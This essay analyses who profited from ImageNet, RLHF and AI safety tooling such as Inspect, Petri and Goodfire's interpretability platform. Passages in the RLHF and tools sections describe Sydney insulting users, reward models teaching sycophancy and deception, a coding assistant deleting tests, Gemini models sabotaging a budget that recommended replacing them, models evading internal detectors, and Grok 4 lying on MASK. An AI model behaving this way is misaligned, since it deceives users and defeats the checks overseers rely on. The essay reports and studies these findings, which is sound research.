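Universities did not lose these researchers entirely. Hinton worked at Google for a decade while keeping a post at Toronto, and in 2019 LeCun worked at both Facebook and New York University, according to Sorensen (2019). When Google bought DNNresearch, ITBusiness.ca reported that Google also gave Hinton's university research group $600,000. That was a little over 1% of the reported purchase price.

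### What the non-commercial terms prevented

A company researcher who wants the full dataset must accept the terms on the employer's behalf, so the ban on commercial use covers the whole company. But ImageNet's published terms do not mention methods developed using the images, or networks trained on them. The universities also could not have sold companies a licence to the photographs, because they do not own the copyright.

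The ban mattered little to a large company like Google, which needed to know that AlexNet's method worked but did not need ImageNet's photographs to build its photo search. According to *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013), Google built networks similar to AlexNet and found that they had twice the average precision of the other approaches it had tried. It then bought the rights to the technology and launched the new search in just over six months. Google trained the system on pictures it had collected itself from the web. It started with about 2,000 categories and used 5,000 pictures for each, or roughly 10 million in all, compared with 1.2 million in the contest.

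A start-up with no search engine and little money had more reason than Google to want the photographs, so the ban was probably a greater obstacle to small companies. A funder worried about large companies would want the opposite. It is hard to judge how much the ban held small companies back, because a company can train a network privately and outsiders may never find out which images it used.

Unlike Celera, ImageNet's team left the methods developed with its data free for others to use. This helped the methods spread quickly, but it also meant the team had no claim on the profits.

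### Reusing trained networks

Networks trained on ImageNet were also useful for other tasks. The early layers learn to detect simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. Most of these features are useful for pictures of almost anything, so a developer can adapt a trained network to a new task by training it a little more on a small collection of new pictures.

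A farm equipment company with 2,000 labelled photographs of crops and weeds may have too few to train a large network from scratch, but enough to adapt one that already recognises leaves and stems. Adapting a network saves the company the cost of labelling perhaps hundreds of thousands more photographs. Li and Deng noted in 2017 that most work still used only about a million of ImageNet's images for this kind of initial training, which means that much of the value came from a small part of the collection.

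This may have been the most widespread benefit to companies, but also the hardest to trace. NSF lists several start-ups it supported that larger companies later bought. They include Blue River Technology, which makes weed-spotting machines and now belongs to John Deere, and GrokStyle, a visual shopping tool that Meta acquired in 2019. These cases show that companies profited from publicly funded research on images, but not that they profited from ImageNet in particular, because NSF does not claim that the start-ups used it.

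### Nvidia and the demand for chips

In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for work other than drawing video games. Investors were unimpressed, and by the end of 2008 the company's share price had fallen by 70%. But training a neural network involves a huge number of simple calculations that a graphics chip can do at the same time. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two Nvidia graphics cards, which was hundreds of times faster than using an ordinary processor.

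Understanding AI credits AlexNet with making Nvidia's chips the industry standard for training neural networks. A company could learn the method from a paper for free but still had to buy the chips, which made them a complementary asset. Like the makers of DNA sequencing machines, Nvidia could profit no matter which of its customers succeeded.

In 2012 investors valued Nvidia at less than $10 billion. In the three months to 25 October 2026, it earned $65.3 billion in profit on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres supplied about 93% of the revenue. Nvidia kept 56% of its revenue as profit, so a large part of the profit from AI now goes to its chip supplier.

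No one knows how much of that profit is due to ImageNet. Nvidia had invested heavily in CUDA before the dataset existed, and Hinton's group was already using Nvidia's chips for speech recognition in 2009. Many of the chips now train and run language models, which learn mainly from text. But if even a thousandth of the profit from that one quarter were due to ImageNet, Nvidia's gain would be $65 million, more than Google reportedly paid for DNNresearch.

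### What companies would have had anyway

Several other collections of labelled images existed, but none was a close substitute.

| Collection | Size | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (2012 version) | 21,738 images | Only 20 categories |
| TinyImages | 80 million images | Very low resolution, with many wrong labels |
| ESP | Millions of images | Only 60,000 available to the public |
| COCO | More than 328,000 images | Released in 2014, after AlexNet |

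A large company could have afforded to build its own ImageNet. The 19 years of labelling in Li and Deng's plan, about 167,000 hours, would cost $1.7 million at an assumed wage of $10 an hour. At a quarter of the planned speed, the labelling would cost about $7 million, still far less than the price of DNNresearch. Google's photo search also shows that a company could collect millions of training pictures once it had a reason to.

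The contest would have been harder to replace. A company that built a private collection could have trained its own networks on it, but would have had little reason to let a university group in Toronto use it and publish the results. Academics also had weak incentives to build datasets. In Schwarz (2025), *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student, recalls that "prestige comes from building models" rather than datasets.

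Google's experience is the best evidence that the contest made a difference. Before AlexNet won in 2012, Google already had plenty of images, powerful computers and a research group working on large neural networks. It had also used neural networks to improve speech recognition by more than 20%, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Google And Embedded Vision* (2012). Yet the approaches it had tried for photo search were half as precise as the networks it built after AlexNet's win.

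Neural networks were already improving without ImageNet. In 2011 DanNet, a network from a Swiss laboratory that also used graphics chips, won four image recognition contests with smaller datasets. Somebody would probably have shown before long that such networks worked on a large dataset too. If so, ImageNet mainly gave companies the technology earlier, perhaps by a few years. The number of years is a guess, but it matters a great deal, because companies' gain from ImageNet is the value of having the technology earlier, not the value of everything they have since built with it.

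### Who else gained, and who bore the costs

Academics got a free dataset and a fair test of their ideas. Toronto's victory with two graphics cards shows that a small group could still beat large companies in 2012. The AlexNet paper had more than 172,000 citations by March 2025, and Hinton shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Users also gained, because they could search their photographs without labelling each one by hand. Nobody seems to have put a value on this, so we can't compare users' gains with the companies' profits in the way the chatbot surveys do.

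Fei-Fei Li's laboratory took much of the financial risk. Li later wrote that the lab spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances" while finishing the dataset, without knowing whether anyone would use it.

About 49,000 people in 167 countries labelled the images between 2007 and 2010. Understanding AI notes that they cost less than Princeton undergraduates and that Li's team had to pay them only when it had work for them. This flexibility made the project affordable but gave the workers no steady income. They received a payment for each task but no share of any later returns.

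The photographers and the people in their pictures received nothing. Deng and colleagues describe finding pictures through search engines and checking the labels, but their procedure has no step for asking permission. The terms of access require each researcher to defend Princeton and Stanford against claims over the use of copyrighted images. That protects the universities, but it doesn't pay the photographers or give the people pictured any say in how companies use what they learned from their faces.

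## How training on human feedback passed from alignment research into products

Companies that used ImageNet to improve image recognition did what its builders had hoped. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, is harder to judge. Alignment researchers developed it as a step towards safer AI, and within six years OpenAI had used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

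OpenAI and DeepMind paid for this work themselves. In 2017 OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company. The history of RLHF can therefore show whether alignment methods end up in products, but not who captures the returns from public funding.

### How the method works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for each attempt and learns to act in ways that raise it. This works for a computer game that keeps score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used people's comparisons of attempts instead. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to give scores that predicted these choices, and the robot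 trained on those scores. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach the robot a backflip.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. With the help of about 40 contractors, OpenAI trained a new version, InstructGPT, in three steps:

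1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

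Ranking saves time, because one ranking of nine answers supplies 36 comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a score r and uses the scores to predict which of two answers a person would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

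The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that trains against it for long enough may find answers that score well but that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the imitation model:

training score = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, p_old is the probability that the imitation model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.2 and a strange answer scores 3 but has become 100 times more likely than before. The penalty is about 0.9, which leaves about 2.1. An ordinary answer that scores 2.5 and is no more likely than before has no penalty, so it does better.

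### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalls that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They therefore had little interest in how people could judge the work of an AI more capable than themselves, a problem that worried him. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could move on to possible solutions, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and some of the team later began applying the results to products.

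InstructGPT showed that training on human feedback also made commercial sense. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. A blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, said that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested".

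The small model knew less than the large one. Raters judged answers to prompts like those OpenAI's customers submitted, more than half of which asked for open-ended writing or ideas. RLHF at first made the model worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in more next-word training. RLHF mainly made existing abilities easier to use, which matters for acceleration because a more useful model brings in more money.

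ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT using the same methods as InstructGPT, but collected the data slightly differently. Trainers wrote both sides of sample conversations and ranked alternative replies from the chatbot. OpenAI also started from a newer language model, GPT-3.5, and released ChatGPT on a free website that anyone could use. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

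### Days or weeks of acceleration

In an essay published that same month, Christiano argued that RLHF had been good for safety and had sped up AI very little. A critic replied in a comment that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. The two then estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result.

| | The critic | Christiano |
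|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment due to ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Probably accepts this, as 2–5% of all AI investment |
| Effect of each extra dollar on powerful AI | 3 to 5 times that of average AI spending | No such multiplier |
| Acceleration from releasing ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | At least half | Small |
| Would others have developed RLHF? | Doubtful | Yes, once it mattered commercially |

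The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023, including internal spending by companies such as Google, at $200 billion to $500 billion. The critic thought this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that the success or failure of particular products explained about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to reach $10 billion, which the critic thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano had at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he had been thinking of a much smaller total for AI investment.

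Converting extra spending into weeks of progress is harder. If progress were proportional to spending, 2% to 5% more money for one year would add one to two and a half weeks of progress. Christiano guessed that a one-year increase would add less than a week, and a lasting increase one to two weeks. His figure of one to four weeks was for the overall effect of the ChatGPT release.

The critic expected much of the new money to go directly into building general-purpose AI, rather than into applications of existing models, and so gave each dollar three to five times the weight. The critic also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and expected the new investment to attract further investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to four weeks by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which covers the critic's whole range, so the multiplier alone could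 explain the gap between the two estimates. The critic admitted to "huge uncertainty" about the multiplier.

Both estimates are for releasing ChatGPT, not for inventing RLHF. If RLHF accounted for half the effect, its share would be four to eight weeks on the critic's figures. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations, which would make RLHF's share close to zero. He separately guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, which he put at "a few days". A 0.3% speedup over those four years would be about four days.

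For a funder of alignment research, how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT is a more important disagreement than how much ChatGPT sped up AI. Even if ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by 16 weeks, little of that would be the fault of alignment researchers if OpenAI could have built nearly the same product without them.

The two also disagreed about who else would have developed the method. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have tried this or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and that the only other company with a comparable system was Anthropic, whose staff included many of the same people. The objection is fair, because it is hard to find a team that developed RLHF for commercial reasons alone. But a company might have had little reason to start before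 language models were good enough to sell, so the absence of such a team by 2022 is weak evidence that none would have appeared by 2024.

### How much better than imitation

The InstructGPT study offers the most direct evidence on whether imitation alone would have been enough. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only by imitation. That is a clear improvement, but the figure doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were or how many customers would have noticed.

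OpenAI later trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model, apparently starting from the same family of language models. Christiano judged the improvement modest, and a commenter who used OpenAI's models most days had noticed a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. However, text-davinci-002 had already learned from human feedback, because it imitated answers that people had rated highly as well as answers that people had written. Comparing the two later models therefore shows only what reinforcement learning added.

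In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot that had apparently not gone through RLHF. The Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and it argued with users and insulted them. The newsletter *AI #1* reports that Sydney told a user who had published its rules that those rules mattered more than not harming that user. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, an early post, judged the chatbot's behaviour worse than anything the post's author had seen people get from ChatGPT. Microsoft's early accounts of the training mentioned fine-tuning and filters but not RLHF, and outside observers concluded that it had skipped that step. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft that the model needed more training.

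The critic took Sydney as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Another participant answered that Microsoft had done the imitation training badly, since Sydney often repeated itself and earlier models trained by imitation did not. Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in that Microsoft had built it in a hurry and it could search the web, so it sometimes read articles about its own behaviour. Sydney is good evidence that careless training can embarrass a company, but weaker evidence that careful imitation training would have failed.

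Sydney is also evidence against the idea that withholding RLHF would have kept chatbots off the market. Microsoft released one anyway, and when users complained, it limited the length of conversations rather than withdrawing the product. But Microsoft hurried in large part because of ChatGPT's success, so it might have waited longer if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

### Cheaper substitutes and current practice

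In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, *Direct Preference Optimization* introduced DPO, a method that needs neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model. It matched or outperformed existing forms of RLHF with almost no tuning.

DPO relies on a mathematical shortcut. With the penalty described above, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to p_old × exp(r/β). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how to turn this around and recover the reward from the probabilities:

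r = β × log(p_new / p_old) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. The language model's probabilities can then predict which answer people prefer, and training can adjust them directly to fit people's choices. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. The difference in reward is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, which implies that people prefer the first answer two-thirds of the time. If people choose it more often than that, training raises its probability further.

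DPO supports Christiano's view that companies would have found something simpler that worked about as well. But it still uses people's comparisons, so it replaces only the reinforcement learning. It also builds on the mathematics of RLHF and might have taken longer to appear without it. DPO made this kind of training cheaper, which helped developers with less money and expertise than OpenAI.

Both approaches remain in use. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) examined ten technical reports, published between April 2025 and April 2026, on leading image generators and found that developers had settled on DPO combined with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. For language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF as a process in which companies keep updating the comparisons and the reward models. Developers can also use another AI model to make the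 comparisons. This is cheaper than paying people, but the model being trained may inherit the other model's biases.

Human preferences now matter less in training models for some of their most valuable uses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, notes that developers often skip preference training when they teach models to reason or to act as agents. Instead, they use reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a clear shift between 2023 and 2025 towards combining imitation with reinforcement learning. Imitation alone was therefore not enough, but the reinforcement learning that companies added often did not depend on human feedback.

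This suggests that RLHF could have sped up AI development in a way the 2023 estimates left out. Companies that had learned to run reinforcement learning on language models for RLHF may have found it easier to switch to checkable rewards. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this saved, and it could be small, since DeepMind and OpenAI both had years of experience with reinforcement learning in games and robotics.

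Overall, later evidence supports Christiano's view of the method and the critic's view of the product. DPO soon offered a simpler alternative to RLHF, while the AI investment that followed ChatGPT has far exceeded $10 billion. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments alone are about 90 times that amount. But much of that spending reflects more capable models, some of which companies would have built even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in 2022.

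### What RLHF did for safety

RLHF made language models more truthful. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also better at following explicit instructions, such as a length limit.

The results for harmful content were mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but no less without that instruction, and much more when prompted to be toxic. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias. RLHF had made the model better at doing what users wanted, including when they wanted something harmful. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, but it still complied with some.

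Christiano also says that RLHF helped research. Once it worked, researchers could study its failures in real systems instead of arguing about hypothetical ones, and more ambitious proposals such as debate use many of the same techniques. This benefit may be worth more than the direct improvements, but it is difficult to measure. Whether it justifies even a few days of acceleration depends on how a funder weighs safety against speed.

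The main remaining fault is that the method rewards what people approve of, which is not always what is true or good for them. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists sycophancy, or insincere agreement with the user, and warns that a model may learn to deceive people if that wins their approval. Large models trained without RLHF are also sycophantic. Other faults came more clearly from the raters. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. InstructGPT also tended to hedge, probably because OpenAI had told contractors to reward humility. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and noted that none had hard scientific evidence.

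The contractors were also a narrow group, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time, and OpenAI usually had one person judge each comparison to save money. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of these contractors and OpenAI's researchers, not with human values in general.

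Checkable rewards avoid some of these faults, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. But a coding assistant can earn that reward by deleting the tests. And for a long legal argument or a plan for a new experiment, there may be no test to run and no rater who can reliably spot the mistakes. Christiano hoped researchers would turn to this problem once the basic method worked.

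## Who uses open evaluation and interpretability tools

OpenAI and DeepMind paid for RLHF themselves, but some of the software that AI companies use to test their models came from the UK government. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing toolkit, Inspect, for anyone to use for free in May 2024. Companies can also use published interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. A free testing tool mostly saves a company money, whereas interpretability research could help it build a more powerful model.

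### What Inspect does and what it replaced

The documentation for AISI's Inspect toolkit describes a test as having three parts. The dataset contains questions and their correct answers, the solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer checks whether that answer is right. In one sample question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to work out where she will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, then to criticise and improve its answer. The scorer then uses a model to check the result against the stored answer, "pantry". A researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing one setting.

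More realistic tests let the model act. For a hacking exercise, Inspect can give the model a command line inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the tester's computer. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) describes other features from a talk by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. Inspect can wait for a person to approve a risky action, resume a large test after a network failure without repeating finished work, and log every message so that others can reproduce the result.

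Before Inspect, organisations often wrote their own code to run the same published tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* says this led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review. Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, opened with dozens in November 2024 and had more than 200 by June 2026. It includes most of the tests that leading developers commonly report, so it measures abilities such as coding and mathematics as well as safety.

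Shared software also makes it easier to see why two scores differ. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used Inspect to test AI agents and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 67% under that rule (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), but 20% if it were allowed only one attempt.

In an example with invented figures, adapting a published test costs $8,000 of an engineer's time, so an organisation that needs 50 tests would spend $400,000. Ten organisations working separately would spend $4 million. A free collection would save each of them $400,000, which could be a large part of a nonprofit's budget but would hardly matter to OpenAI. As with satellite maps for gold companies, small organisations should gain most in proportion to their size.

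### Independent testers and governments

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, already had its own testing software when Inspect appeared. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo switched after a three-month trial. Apollo worried about losing control over the design, waiting longer for new features and spending weeks moving its old tests, but decided that avoiding duplicate work and sharing tests easily with partners mattered more. Allaire's team also impressed Apollo by adding many features the morning after Apollo requested them.

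AISI quotes Apollo as describing secure sandboxes and interpretability tools as "features which would take us months to build ourselves". But Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to add these features, so its decision to use Inspect was partly a bet that AISI would keep paying for the software.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. AISI reports that other government institutions have also adopted the toolkit. Arcadia Impact, which manages Inspect Evals, names the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research organisation RAND as users of the collection. More than 240 people had contributed to Inspect by June 2026, up from just over 50 in November 2024. On 18 June 2026, AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the computing systems needed for large-scale testing, with some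 of the code for them.

Funding for maintenance has not kept pace with use. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 from AISI for three months' work on Inspect Evals, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff rather than the three it had requested. It appealed for another $50,000, warning that most bug fixes might otherwise stop, and donors supplied the full amount. One donor, Apollo's head Marius Hobbhahn, thought a large funder should give the project hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

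The shortage lowered the quality of the tests. Users told Arcadia that they did not fully trust the code and ran their own checks, duplicating some of the work the collection should save. Some tests crashed, while others gave wrong results without any warning. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that maintainers check new tests on random samples of questions because running every question can be expensive. This risks missing important faults. Spending $50,000 on upkeep seems good value, given that two governments' testing institutes were relying on this code.

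### What AI companies have disclosed

xAI has given direct evidence of using Inspect. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company reports using it to run CyBench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, of which Grok 4 solved 43% without guidance. A year later, for xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company ran several cybersecurity tests in Grok Build, its own coding agent. Inspect was evidently convenient for xAI but not essential.

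Anthropic's use is more regular but less direct. In October 2025 it released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model puts another through simulated situations and a third checks the transcripts for deception and other bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and The Decoder reports that Petri builds on Inspect. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire helped found, so that other companies will regard Petri's results as neutral. The British government also benefits from Anthropic's work, because AISI uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

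Google DeepMind built Gram, its tool for testing whether models sabotage their work, on Petri, so Gram probably relies on Inspect too, at least indirectly. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of Gram's simulated scenarios. In one scenario, a model summarised a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Findings like this help developers tell whether a model has a lasting fault or is reacting to a dramatic prompt.

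Husain's notes list Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI among the companies that have adopted Inspect, but the list comes from a talk by the toolkit's creator. The evidence that OpenAI uses Inspect is weaker. The Decoder mentions that Petri was used in a collaboration with OpenAI, which does not show that OpenAI runs Inspect for its own tests.

### Two model designs that drew on interpretability

Petri and Inspect test how a model behaves. Interpretability researchers look for the mechanisms behind that behaviour, and in 2022 Anthropic published a study of one, the induction head. If a story introduces "Marie Delacroix" and later repeats "Marie", an induction head uses the word that followed the earlier "Marie" to make "Delacroix" more likely to come next. Anthropic argued that induction heads explain much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

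Induction heads rely on attention, the part of a language model that compares each word with the other words in the text. Attention requires computation that grows with n² for a text of n words. Researchers had been trying to replace it with state space models, which carry a running summary of the text and whose computation grows with only n × log n. Going from 1,000 words to 10,000 multiplies attention's computation by 100 and a state space model's by about 13.

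Induction heads recall what followed a word earlier in the text, and the models that needed less compute were bad at this. "Hungry Hungry Hippos", published in December 2022, used this kind of recall as a test and introduced H3, a design built to pass it. The paper credits Anthropic's paper as an inspiration, as does "Hyena Hierarchy", which introduced a later design that builds on H3.

In this case, interpretability research helped people design a more efficient model, but it is hard to say how much, because researchers had been testing neural networks on similar recall tasks for years and might have found the weakness anyway. An interpretability researcher who discussed the H3 paper in 2023 knew of no leading model that had benefited from an idea credited to the field. Both designs influenced later models, including Mamba, a state space model that adapts part of H3, and Evo 2, a DNA model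 that uses a version of Hyena. Leading AI companies publish little about how they build their models, so outsiders cannot rule out that interpretability research has influenced those models since 2023.

Most new model designs stop helping once models become much larger, so the apparent failure of H3 and Hyena to reach the leading models is only weak evidence about the next idea from interpretability. A single success could be very valuable, which is why people disagree about whether researchers should publish findings that might lead to one.

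### Goodfire and the risk of training on a detector

Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, is trying to turn interpretability into a business. On 5 February 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). As with Isomorphic, the valuation reflects investors' hopes rather than profit.

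Goodfire sells a platform for examining a model, changing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. It also helps customers find out what their scientific models have learned. Prima Mente, a healthcare company, had a model that detected Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the fragments' length, which the scientific literature had not linked to diagnosis. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* also names the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, as partners.

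Goodfire still publishes some of its research. In June 2026 it posted work on predicting what a model will learn from its training data, on detecting when a model recognizes that it is being tested, and on why larger models learn more. Other researchers can use these findings, but Goodfire works only with selected partners on its platform.

The company is investing more in using interpretability during training. It reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations, or made-up statements, by detecting them inside the model and training against them. Some alignment researchers object that this can ruin the detector, because the model may learn to evade it instead of learning to be accurate.

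Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 false statements, and the detector catches 80 of them. After training, it flags only 8. The model may now make 10 false statements, of which the detector still catches 80%, or it may make 50, of which the detector catches only 16%. The detector flags 8 statements in both cases, so its results alone can't distinguish them.

Goodfire argues that ordinary training is worse than this practice because developers feed in data and watch a few overall measures, often without knowing what the model has learned or why. Training that targets the relevant part of the model should be more precise. Developers can also guard against a ruined detector by checking the model with methods not used in training, such as having people look up the facts.

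This answer works well for hallucinations, because people can check facts without looking inside the model. It is weaker for deception about a model's aims. If a model behaves well whenever anyone is watching, a detector of its internal states may provide the only warning, and training against that detector could remove the warning. A developer could keep a second detector out of training, but a model that learns to evade the first may also evade the second if both rely on similar signs.

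### When safety scores track capability

A safety test can mislead even if nobody trains against it, because more capable models may score better without any work on their safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They first gave each of 26 chatbots a single capability score, using 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination of results that varied most from one model to another. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed:

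correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and the formula assumes no ties. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and reversed rankings −100%.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
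|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Acting ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
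| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could raise its scores on about half of the safety tests just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one version of a bias test, BBQ, as a safety measure. That version has a correlation of 76.8% with capability, and BBQ's creators meant it only as a comparison for a harder version.

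Small choices in scoring can produce this problem. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, also rewards accuracy. If a model always reports the same confidence, its average score on yes-or-no questions is

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. A model that is 100% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident but scores 0.10. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chatbots, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

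These results are a good reason for companies not to advertise a rise in such scores as safety progress without a further check. They don't show that the tests speed up AI, because a test can track capability without helping anyone increase it. They also don't show that the underlying problem will go away on its own. For example, GPQA was built to study how people could get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do, and a model's score when it works alone is little evidence of whether they can.

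The sample also ranged from tiny models to some of the best free models of early 2024, and a range that wide tends to raise correlations. The same tests might be less closely tied to capability among today's strongest models alone. Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory counterproductive, which correlations cannot establish.

Ren and other researchers followed up in 2025 with MASK, a test designed to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It records a model's answer when the model has an incentive to lie, then separately asks the model what it believes. A model that is wrong but honest gives the same answer both times, so it does not count as lying. xAI reported that Grok 4 lied on 43% of MASK's questions.

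xAI later changed the scoring so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. By that measure, Grok 4.6 lied 1.90% of the time and the less capable Grok 4.5 only 0.67%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but here a rise in capability clearly did not bring a rise in measured honesty. The change in scoring seems reasonable, since an actor playing a liar isn't lying. It also means that nobody can use the 43% and the 1.90% to show how much xAI's models improved. An open test lets a company correct a mistake in the scoring, but also lets it choose the version it reports.

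### What each tool could be worth to a developer

Inspect lowers the cost of testing. Petri can also improve a company's models by finding faults before customers do, and Goodfire says its platform can help repair them. Research on induction heads offered a new way to build models. A high score on a safety test can improve a company's reputation even if its models are no safer.
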